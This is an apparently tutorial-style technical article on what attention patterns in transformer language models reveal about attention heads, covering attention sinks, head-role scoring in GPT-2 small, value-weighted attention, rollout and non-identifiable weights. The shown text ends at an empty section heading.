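# Attention patterns as evidence for what attention heads do, and the correction for attention to the first token

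## What is an attention pattern, and what does one number in it mean?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. For every piece of a text, each head computes a set of weights over that piece and the pieces before it. The weights control how much the head carries over from one place in the text to another. A table of these weights is easy to draw, and researchers have used such drawings to infer what heads do since the transformer was introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). That paper reported, after an inspection of the weights, that individual heads learn different tasks.

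Attention weights are less reliable evidence of what a head does than drawings of them make it seem. A weight measures how much a head takes from a position, but not what it takes or whether the rest of the model uses it. In many heads, most of the weight also falls on the first position, whatever the text is about.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the tokenizer of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, which stands for no word. Positions count from 0, so the BOS token, if a model has one, is at position 0.

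The model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer consists of an attention layer, in which several heads run in parallel, and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state of the residual stream.

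MLP layers handle one position at a time, so information can pass between positions only through attention heads. A model has many heads, and each produces its own table of weights for each text. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) obtained 720 tables from a single run of StarCoder2-3B, a small model for computer code, and 1,920 from a run of the 15-billion-parameter version.

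### One head, step by step

The residual stream vector at position i is x_i. A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It multiplies x_i by the first three to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. In the original transformer, x_i had 512 entries, and each of the eight heads in a layer used queries, keys and values with 64 entries.

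A query from one position and a key from another yield a score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

Here i is the query position, j is the position it may attend to, and d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product in the numerator is large when the query and key are long vectors that point in similar directions. The division keeps scores from growing with d_k. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so without the division, vectors with more entries would tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax (described below) with gradients too small to learn from.

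Scores can depend on position as well as on content. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that, after this rotation, position affects the score only through the distance i − j. A head can therefore learn to favour, for example, the previous token, whatever it is.

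A language model must predict each token from the tokens before it, so the head then applies a causal mask, which replaces the score with minus infinity wherever j is greater than i. For example, the token at position 3 can attend only to positions 0 to 3.

The softmax then turns the scores in each row into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, all others get a positive weight, and the weights of a row sum to one. The number a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The table of all these weights, for one head on one text, is the head's attention pattern. (Vocabulary varies: Cheng and colleagues, for instance, use "attention score" for the number after the softmax.)

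Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, r_i = a_i0 v_0 + a_i1 v_1 + … + a_ii v_i. It multiplies this sum by W_O, which maps it back to the residual stream's dimension, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

A single row worked by hand makes the softmax less abstract. Suppose the text is "Mary waved back" with a BOS token in front, and take the row for "back", at position 3. Let its scores be 4 for the BOS token, 2 for "Mary", 1 for "waved" and 0 for "back" itself. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and they add up to 65.7. Division gives weights of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the head computes

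r_3 = 0.83 v_0 + 0.11 v_1 + 0.04 v_2 + 0.02 v_3

Each extra point of score multiplies the exponential by about 2.7, so a token that scores two points higher than another gets more than seven times as much attention weight. If one token scores much higher than all the others, little weight is left for the rest.

Subtracting 10 from all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, including the 0.83 on the BOS token, although every score is now negative and no key matches the query well. Four equal scores give weights of 0.25 each, however low the scores are. The softmax cannot return a row of zeros. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) stress in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is a strong match. So a weight is a share of a fixed total and does not measure how good a match is. A weight of 0.4 in one row may reflect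 a worse match than a weight of 0.1 in another.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The head's output at position i is the sum over positions j of a_ij · W_O W_V x_j. So one number in the pattern, a_ij, is the factor by which the head multiplies the vector W_O W_V x_j before adding it to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two circuits. The QK circuit (W_Q and W_K) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_O and W_V) determines what it writes when it attends there. An attention pattern shows the result of the QK circuit but not of the OV circuit. To justify treating the two separately, they propose a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they studied (transformers without MLP layers), the output of the second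 run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the run only multiplies them by fixed weights and fixed attention patterns.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports odd side effects of the split between the QK and OV circuits in one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can usefully raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so the same head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Someone looking at the pattern would see "in" attending to "keep" but could not tell whether the head was promoting "mind", "bay" or something else.

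The index j stands for a position, not a word. In the first layer, x_j mostly represents the word at that position, but in later layers it also contains whatever earlier heads and MLP layers have added. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, and there the tokens explain the weight well enough. The words alone don't explain the weight of 0.87 that another head gave from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in an unrelated phrase about having had a real laugh. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight dropped to 0.08.

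### Reading the heat map

Researchers usually draw a pattern as a heat map, a square grid with one row per query position and one column per attended position, with position 0 at the top left. Brighter cells mean larger weights. The grid below shows the complete pattern for "Mary waved back". Its bottom row is the one worked through earlier, and all the numbers are invented.

| Query token | BOS | Mary | waved | back |
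|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | | | |
| Mary | 0.88 | 0.12 | | |
| waved | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| back | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The causal mask empties the upper right, so every such picture is a triangle. The top row always holds a single 1 because, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself. The next row divides its weight between two cells, and the one after that among three. Bright cells near the top corner mean very little, because a head with no preference would give 0.5 to each cell of row 1 and 0.01 to each cell of row 99.

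A bright main diagonal means that each token attends to itself, so the head moves nothing between positions and only transforms what is already there. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B have at least 40% of their total weight on this diagonal.

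A line one step below the diagonal means that each token attends to the token before it. Lines further down mean attention to more distant tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cheng and colleagues show some heads whose weight concentrates at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and others where the distance exceeds 500. The lines persisted when they gave the models they studied randomly generated prompts, which is good evidence that these heads respond to distance and hardly at all to content. A diagonal line on a single text is weaker evidence, because repetition in the text can also produce one. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which analyses memorised text in language models, shows diagonal lines that appear when a passage roughly repeats an earlier one, and these lines shift when the repeated sequence gains extra tokens. Comparing several texts can distinguish the two cases.

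A vertical stripe means that many different tokens attend to the same position. *Guess or Recall?* traces some stripes to line breaks. These stripes start partway down, at the diagonal, because only the line break and the tokens after it can attend to it. A stripe in the first column runs the full height of the picture, as in the table above. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) groups vertical stripes under "broadcast patterns" and notes that the attended position is often the first one or a special token.

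The colour scale can hide all of this. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model to fill in blanked-out patches of attention patterns. It failed on raw weights because a few very bright columns swamped everything else, but it worked once they took the logarithm of the weights. The logarithm keeps the order of the cells but changes how far apart they look. It also undoes most of the softmax. The logarithms of the worked row are −0.19, −2.19, −3.19 and −4.19, which are the original scores minus 4.19. A heat map on a logarithmic scale therefore shows the scores, shifted by a constant in each row, and a faint but distinct line on it may represent hardly any weight.

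### The BOS token and the attention sink

The stripe in the first column marks what Xiao and colleagues called an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from many query positions. They averaged the attention maps of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the first two layers, tokens attended mostly to their recent neighbours, but in every layer above those, they attended heavily to the initial token.

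The share of attention that makes a sink is set by convention. Súkeník and colleagues count a head as a sink head when at least 40% of its total weight goes to the BOS token. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for tokens that carry little information. They count a token as a sink if its column sums to more than some multiple of the average column sum, and mention 1,000 as a multiple in use. Because every row sums to one, the average column also sums to one, so no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens could qualify at that multiple.

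By either standard, sinks are common. The survey reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Súkeník and colleagues count 0.6% of Llama 3.1-8B's heads as having a strong diagonal, and these make up more than a tenth of its non-sink heads. Non-sink heads are therefore less than 6% of the total, and sink heads more than 94%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks in small models as well, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) still finds many heads that give the first token a non-trivial share of their attention.

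The sink is usually at the BOS token, but the two are distinct. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-2's developers inserted a start marker before cutting the training texts into chunks, so most chunks had a more or less random token at position 0. The model still developed a sink at the start of the text. When position 0 does hold a BOS token, the vector there carries no information about the text that follows, because the mask lets that token attend only to itself.

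When the first-token weight a_i0 is 0.83, the weights on all the other tokens sum to only 0.17. Whatever the head does with those tokens shows up, if at all, in the faint cells to the right of the stripe in the first column. Deleting that column and rescaling the rest would make those cells easy to see, but whether they then describe what the head does depends on why the first token got so much weight.

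## How do researchers get from an attention pattern to a proposed head role?

A head role is a short description of what a head does across texts, such as "attends to the previous token". Researchers find most roles by first noticing a pattern in heat maps. But nobody can look at every head on every text, and a few striking heat maps can mislead, so researchers then measure the pattern with a number they can compute for every head in a model.

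Much of this work has used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Researchers name each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0, so L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4.

### Looking first

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows the attention patterns of GPT-2 small's heads on a single text as a grid of thumbnails. Some types of head are recognizable even at that size. Several heads in layer 0 attended from each token to itself, others attended to the first token, and some heads in the deeper layers showed only a few sharp connections between particular tokens.

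To find out what the sharp connections had in common, they ranked 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia for each head by the largest single attention weight in the sentence. The top sentences often suggest a role straight away. Those for L11H2 show attention from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Amman, Jordan". Those for L10H10 show attention from a half-finished acronym to the word that supplies its next letter. After the "AM" of "AMSA", for example, the head attended to "Safety" in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority". In both cases, the attended word would help predict the next token.

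However, these are the sentences on which each head attended most strongly, so they may not show its typical behavior. Vig and Belinkov found that most heads picked out several kinds of pattern. Ranking sentences this way is a good source of guesses about a head's role, but it doesn't show how much of the head's attention a guess accounts for.

### Averages over a corpus

To measure that, Vig and Belinkov computed averages over 10,000 of the sentences. (They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, a step that a later section takes up.) Their simplest measure was the share of a head's attention that goes to a given part of speech:

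share(tag) = Σ a_ij · [token j has the tag] / Σ a_ij

The sums run over all sentences and all pairs of positions, and the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. L9H0 gave nouns 43% of its attention, about twice the average of 21% over all heads. The comparison with the average is needed because nouns are common, so any head will give them a good deal of attention. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than double the average share.

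A second measure, dependency alignment, replaces the bracket with a test of grammar. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. With an automatic parser to find the links, the measure is

alignment = Σ a_ij · [tokens i and j are linked] / Σ a_ij

The third measure, variability, asks whether the pattern changes from one sentence to the next. If ā_ij is the average of a_ij over all sentences,

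variability = Σ |a_ij − ā_ij| / (2 Σ a_ij)

A head that attends to the same positions in every sentence scores 0, and the maximum score is 1. If a head puts all its weight on one position in half of the sentences and on another position in the other half, the weight on each of those positions is always 0.5 away from its average, and the head scores 0.5. A low score suggests that the head responds to position, and a high score suggests that it responds to content.

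Vig and Belinkov expected heads with low variability to align poorly with grammar, since such heads ignore what the words are. Two heads in layer 0 fit this expectation. One attended mostly to the current token and had an alignment of 0.04, and the other spread its attention about evenly over the earlier tokens and had one of 0.10. But L4H11 had the highest alignment of all 144 heads, at 0.42, and the lowest variability, at 0.004.

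L4H11 has the highest grammatical alignment of any head in the model, but its heat map shows that it attends to the previous token. If a head always puts all of its weight on the previous token, both sums in the alignment formula run over adjacent pairs only, so its alignment is the fraction of adjacent tokens that are linked. In these sentences that fraction was 42%. L4H11 therefore scored the same as a head that always attends to the previous token and has no sensitivity to grammar.

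Other heads have the same problem. The chance that two tokens are linked falls from 0.42 for neighbours to 0.07 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 10, so any head that attends to nearby tokens will show some alignment for that reason alone. Across heads, alignment and average attention distance had a correlation of −0.73. Vig and Belinkov also compared alignment with the share of all token pairs that are linked, but that baseline includes distant pairs, which are rarely linked, so a head can exceed it just by attending to nearby tokens. A fairer baseline would use pairs at the distances where the head attends.

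"Attends to a grammatical partner" and "attends to the previous token" predict similar patterns on English text, so a high score for one is not evidence against the other. To distinguish such roles, researchers can state each one as the pattern it predicts, think of other roles that would produce nearly the same pattern, and choose texts on which the predictions differ. For L4H11, suitable texts would include sentences whose grammatically linked words are far apart, or text that has no grammar.

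### Repeated random tokens

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ran GPT-2 small on text of this kind in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They needed role labels to check their method of comparing heads by weight matrices. They made 128 sequences of 200 tokens, each consisting of 100 random tokens repeated once. The tokens came from roughly the first 20,000 of GPT-2's 50,257, because tokens with higher numbers tend to be rare. On these sequences, L4H11 gave the previous token an average weight of 0.988. Random tokens have no grammar, so the previous-token role can explain this weight but the dependency role cannot.

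The reason for repeating the tokens comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues had found such heads in two-layer models without MLP layers, where they could recognise them from the weights. That analysis is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend from the second A to the token that followed the first A (prefix matching) and raise the probability of that token (copying).

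Ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, but it makes induction hard to identify. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head that attends from the second "cat" to "sat" may be doing induction. But "sat" also plausibly follows "cat", so the head could have learned to attend to any earlier word that would fit well next, whether or not it had followed "cat" before. Olsson and colleagues give this alternative explanation as their reason for using random sequences. In a repeated random sequence, no token fits after another better than the rest do, so the model's knowledge of English is of little help and only the first copy of the sequence indicates which token comes next.

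The same sequences also distinguish induction from simpler roles. For example, "lamp seven often lamp seven often" repeats three random words once. The table shows where a head in each role would attend from the second copy, with positions in brackets.

| Query token | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (3) | often (2) | lamp (0) | seven (1) |
| seven (4) | lamp (3) | seven (1) | often (2) |
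| often (5) | seven (4) | often (2) | lamp (3) |

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head attends one position further on. No two roles predict the same cell in any row. If the block had only two words, the induction and previous-token columns would be identical, which is one reason to use long blocks.

Each score is the average weight in the predicted cells. If the block has n tokens, the scores are

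previous-token score = mean of a_i,i−1 over all i from 1 on

duplicate-token score = mean of a_i,i−n over the second copy

induction score = mean of a_i,i−n+1 over the second copy

On a heat map, these are the average brightness of three lines parallel to the main diagonal. The average along the main diagonal itself gives an identity score. Yamagiwa and colleagues report these top scores for GPT-2 small, with n = 100:

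| Score | Cells averaged | Highest | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | a_i,i | L0H3, 0.966 | L0H1, 0.918 |
| Previous-token | a_i,i−1 | L4H11, 0.988 | L3H7, 0.533 |
| Duplicate-token | a_i,i−100 | L0H5, 0.703 | L3H0, 0.660 |
| Induction | a_i,i−99 | L5H1, 0.936 | L5H5, 0.927 |

For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would have a duplicate-token or induction score of about 0.007.

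Vig and Belinkov had already singled out L5H1, the head at the top of the induction ranking, in 2019. It had the longest average attention distance of any head, 14.2 tokens in sentences that averaged under 28, yet its attention was sharply focused. They described it as concentrating on words in repeated phrases, which is accurate but fits a duplicate-token head as well as an induction head. We can tell which it is from the random-token scores. L5H1 scores 0.936 for induction and is not among the top ten heads for duplicate tokens, where the tenth scores only 0.023.

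### What a high score leaves open

Random tokens rule out alternative explanations that depend on language, but others remain. In all 128 sequences, the induction target is exactly 99 positions back, so a head that always attended 99 positions back, regardless of the tokens, would get a perfect induction score. This is plausible, since some heads in other models attend at fixed distances of several hundred tokens. Using blocks of different lengths would rule out this explanation.

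The tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Three early heads seemed to be involved in detecting that "John" occurs twice. L3H0 attended from the second "John" to the first, as a duplicate-token head should. L5H5 and L6H9 attended instead to "and", the word after the first "John". An induction head would attend there, even though "and" is of no use for noticing a repeated name. Because "and" is only 7 positions back, a fixed distance of 99 cannot explain the high induction scores of these two heads (0.927 and 0.925).

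The induction score also covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. It measures prefix matching but not copying, which an attention pattern cannot show. The TransformerLens tutorial calls the test superficial for this reason, and warns that it also picks up "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the right token and then make it less likely. L10H7 has the tenth-highest induction score in GPT-2 small, 0.367, but makes the correct name less likely in the sentences about John and Mary, so the score's name can be misleading. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately and found that heads with high prefix-matching scores usually had positive copying scores too, so the induction score is still a reasonable filter.

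Researchers also have to choose how high a head must score to be assigned a role. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum from which a clear subset of heads stands out. How clear the subset is depends on the role. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token scores drop from 0.660 for the second-ranked head to 0.133 for the third and 0.045 for the fourth. Induction scores fall from 0.849 for the fifth-ranked head to 0.474 for the sixth and then decline slowly. For previous-token scores, one head is far ahead and the rest decline gradually. Of the model's 144 heads, 69 give more attention, on average, to the previous token than to the token at any other fixed distance. Using that as the criterion would label nearly half the heads "previous-token heads", which would not be very informative.

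Yamagiwa and colleagues considered the top ten heads for the previous-token and induction roles, and gave each head at most one label. The scores of their ten previous-token heads range from 0.988 to 0.330. L5H0 is labeled an induction head with a score of 0.425. L10H1, L9H9 and L9H6 have higher induction scores but don't get that label, because they already had labels from the task with John and Mary. The labels are convenient, but it helps to check the score behind a label like "induction head".

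A middling score can have two different causes. L4H7, for example, has an identity score of 0.358. The head might spread the other 64% of its attention over many different tokens, which would make "attends to itself" a poor description. It might instead put nearly all of that 64% on the first token, and then the description would fit almost everything else it does. Each score is a share of a row that includes the first token, so a head with a heavy attention sink scores low for any other role, however consistently its remaining attention follows that role.

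Finally, a score detects only the behaviour it was defined to measure. Luger and colleagues plot all of a model's heads by such scores and treat those with extreme scores as candidates for closer study. They compute their induction score on ordinary text, but it counts only exact repeats of a token, so it does not detect heads that match rhymes or translations.

### Writing down the expected pattern

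Some head roles don't appear as a diagonal line in the attention pattern. Head L1H5 of GPT-2 small, nicknamed the "self-hating" head, attends to words of the same category as the current word, but not to the current word itself or earlier copies of it. From "cat" it attends to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "green" and "blue". If the text so far contains no other word of the category, it attends to the BOS token.

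These rules are precise enough to fill in a heat map in advance. For example, a prompt might contain shuffled words from a few categories, such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue", with a BOS token in front. Both "purple" tokens should attend to the first "blue", and the second "purple" should not attend to the first. The last "blue" should attend to both "purple" tokens but not to the first "blue". "Sad", "cat" and "24" should attend to the BOS token because no earlier word shares their category. These predictions can be written as a mask M with the same shape as the attention pattern, with 1 in every cell where the rules predict attention and 0 in every other cell.

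Researchers compare a head with the mask by adding up the weight that each row puts on the predicted cells, P_i = Σ_j M_ij a_ij, and averaging −ln P_i over the rows. A row with 0.9 of its weight on the predicted cells contributes 0.11 to the average, a row with 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a row with 0.01 contributes 4.6. A lower score means a closer match, and a few rows with very little weight on those cells can raise the score a lot. L1H5 has an unusually low score among the heads of GPT-2 small. The induction score is similar, but its mask has a single 1 in each row of the second copy, and it averages P_i instead of −ln P_i.

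The choice of prompt matters as much as the formula because it can help rule out other explanations. Repeating words in the prompt tests whether the head attends to words with similar meanings. Such a head would also connect "purple" with "blue", but it should attend to the current token and its copies as well, since they are the closest match in meaning. Shuffling the words tests whether the head attends to recent words and only appears to follow categories because related words tend to be close together in ordinary text.

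However, some rows of the mask are poor evidence. Where the rules predict attention to the BOS token, any head with a strong attention sink matches the prediction well, whether or not it responds to categories. The rules predict this for four of the seven words in the short prompt above, including the opening "blue", which has only the BOS token before it. Only the other three rows can distinguish L1H5 from a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token everywhere.

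## Why can a large attention weight have little influence?

A token with a large attention weight can have little influence on the model's output because the head multiplies the weight by the token's vector, which may be very short. The vector may also carry information from other words in the text, and a quite different set of weights might have produced the same output. People usually look at a heat map of attention weights to find out which tokens influenced the output. The weights describe one step inside a head exactly, but it is harder to tell from them how much each token influenced the output.

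### Short vectors and long ones

Position j contributes a_ij · W_O W_V x_j to a head's output, so the size of its contribution is the attention weight a_ij times the length of the vector W_O W_V x_j. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much, although its cell on the heat map is far fainter.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of the whole product, ‖a_ij · W_O W_V x_j‖, rather than the weight alone. It tests this measure on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. BERT has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend forwards as well as backwards. Its input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage.

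On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, BERT's heads gave large weights to these special tokens and to punctuation, but the same tokens contributed little when measured by the length of the product of weight and vector. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads tended to give it the most attention where its vector was shortest. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. For ordinary words, vector length did not systematically cancel the weight, but it still varied. In one head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

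Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06). BERT's attention layers therefore take less from common words, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show.

A heat map of these products is a value-weighted pattern. Its rows no longer sum to one, so a row in which the head writes almost nothing looks dark all the way across. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) builds on this measure to explain the predictions of a driving model. In BERT, the measure supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues that heads attend to the separator token when there is nothing useful to collect. This evidence doesn't establish whether the first token has the same role in models like GPT-2.

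Length is only part of what a value vector contributes, because its direction matters too. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) analyses a transformer trained on walks across a grid. A head in its first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over all the steps so far, which looks like a head with no job. But the vector it writes for each step is very nearly a sum of three parts:

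W_O W_V x_j ≈ b + (a code for the step) + (a code for the position)

The average of the step codes is a linear function of the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps. The head tracks the walker's position, and this is visible only in the vectors.

The constant b also causes a problem for value-weighted patterns. Since the weights in a row sum to one, the output includes b in full however the head distributes its attention. But b counts towards the length of every vector, so if b is long, every token will seem to contribute a lot, even though much of that contribution would be the same whichever tokens the head attended to. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average vector before they measure lengths, but then they are measuring only how each token's vector differs from the average.

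### Positions and words

The word that labels a column of a heat map can be a poor guide to the vector there, as with the "a" that held information about Zambia. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of BERT's vectors still comes from the word at the same position. If w_k is the input vector for word k and x_j is the vector at position j in some later layer, the estimate is

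share of word k in x_j = ‖∂x_j/∂w_k‖ / Σ_m ‖∂x_j/∂w_m‖

The gradient in the numerator measures how much x_j would change if w_k changed slightly. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

A column's label is still usually a fair name for the position, though it is a poor summary of what the vector there contains. In the last layer, the position's own word was the largest single contributor about 70% of the time. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each word less than 2%. A simple linear map could also identify the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors.

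Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same method to single heads. They first traced each head's output back to the vectors that entered the head. In all but two of BERT's 144 heads, the resulting shares had an average correlation of more than 0.7 with the attention weights. This is close to guaranteed by the arithmetic. If we hold the weights fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to x_j is a_ij times a matrix that is the same for every j, so the shares equal the weights. (For the same reason, this comparison says nothing about differences in vector length.)

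The agreement was much weaker when the output was traced all the way back to the input words. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. Vertical stripes and diagonals also faded. Heads that attended mostly to the separator token drew on words from throughout the text, because the separator's position had accumulated general context.

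This last result is compatible with the finding that the separator token contributes little, though the two seem to conflict. Gradient shares always sum to one, so they describe where an output came from, however small the output was.

Attention rollout takes less computation to trace attention back to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) averages the patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix, then averages that matrix with the identity matrix, which represents what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting matrices of successive layers. For example, suppose a token's average attention weight on "Mary" is 0.6 in layer 2, and the "Mary" position's average weight on "waved" is 0.4 in layer 1. Mixing with the identity matrix halves both weights, so this path adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the token's total for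 "waved".

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. It measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between importance and final-layer attention was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where it used gradients to measure importance instead, the correlation was 0.09 for the raw weights and only 0.13 for rollout.

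Rollout leaves out value vectors and MLP layers. In models with a causal mask, it is also biased towards early tokens, because the first token can attend only to itself and any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer. The mixing step halves this to 0.4, so each layer moves 40% of the remaining share to the first token. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 99.8% of the total to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and say that the method needs an adjustment before use on such models.

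*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and got a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset. The paper's own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output, scored 73.7. Rollout is still used, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that its "information flow" means flow according to rollout, not the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

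### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head's value vectors have only one entry each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first pattern suggests that the middle token matters most and the second that it matters least, but later parts of the model receive the same output from the head in both cases.

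Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough. Take a row of n weights and value vectors with d entries. A set of changes δ_j to the weights leaves the output as it was if

Σ δ_j v_j = 0 and Σ δ_j = 0

The left condition is d equations, and the right one keeps the sum of the weights at one. With n unknowns and d + 1 equations, nonzero solutions always exist if n is greater than d + 1. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. In BERT and GPT-2 small, d is 64. On the 200-token random sequences used to score GPT-2 small's heads, the last row of each pattern could therefore change in at least 135 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

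The theorem does not specify how far the weights can move, and they can move less when the pattern is sharp. If a head puts all its weight on one token, an alternative exists only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others. L4H11, which gave the previous token an average weight of 0.988, is close to this case. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the dimension of the key vectors matters. A head computes each row of weights from a single query of only 64 numbers, so it cannot produce most of the alternative rows.

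Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared it with ordinary attention in BERT models for five language tasks. Patterns dominated by vertical stripes were rarer in effective attention on all five tasks, falling from 27.9% to 5.1% on one. The separator token lost its prominence on most tasks. The classification token kept its weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The findings may differ because Sun and Marasović had fine-tuned their models on tasks that use the classification token for the answer.

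Effective attention can be negative, and its rows need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that avoids this. A more basic difficulty for studying head roles is that effective attention depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it cannot show where the QK circuit directed the head. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both patterns have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third token gets the largest number even when the head gave it a weight of only 0.2.

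Whole models can also solve the same task with different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied languages made of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict which bracket must close next, a model has to identify the last bracket still open, so an obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with perfectly uniform attention instead. The vectors of an opening bracket and its partner can cancel in the sum, which leaves only the brackets that are still open, and the following MLP can compute the answer from those. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate.

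Ordinary training didn't favour the obvious solution either. Two-layer models with one head per layer, trained from 40 random starting points, learned attention patterns that differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do, with an average squared difference of about 2.2 against 2.85. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences of the length they had trained on, but they did considerably worse on much longer ones, so many of them had probably not learned a fully general method.

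Wen and colleagues studied tiny models on an artificial task, and they don't claim that readable patterns never occur. Their result is a good reason not to infer a model's algorithm from one head's pattern, though the pattern still shows where that head attended.

### "Attention is not explanation"

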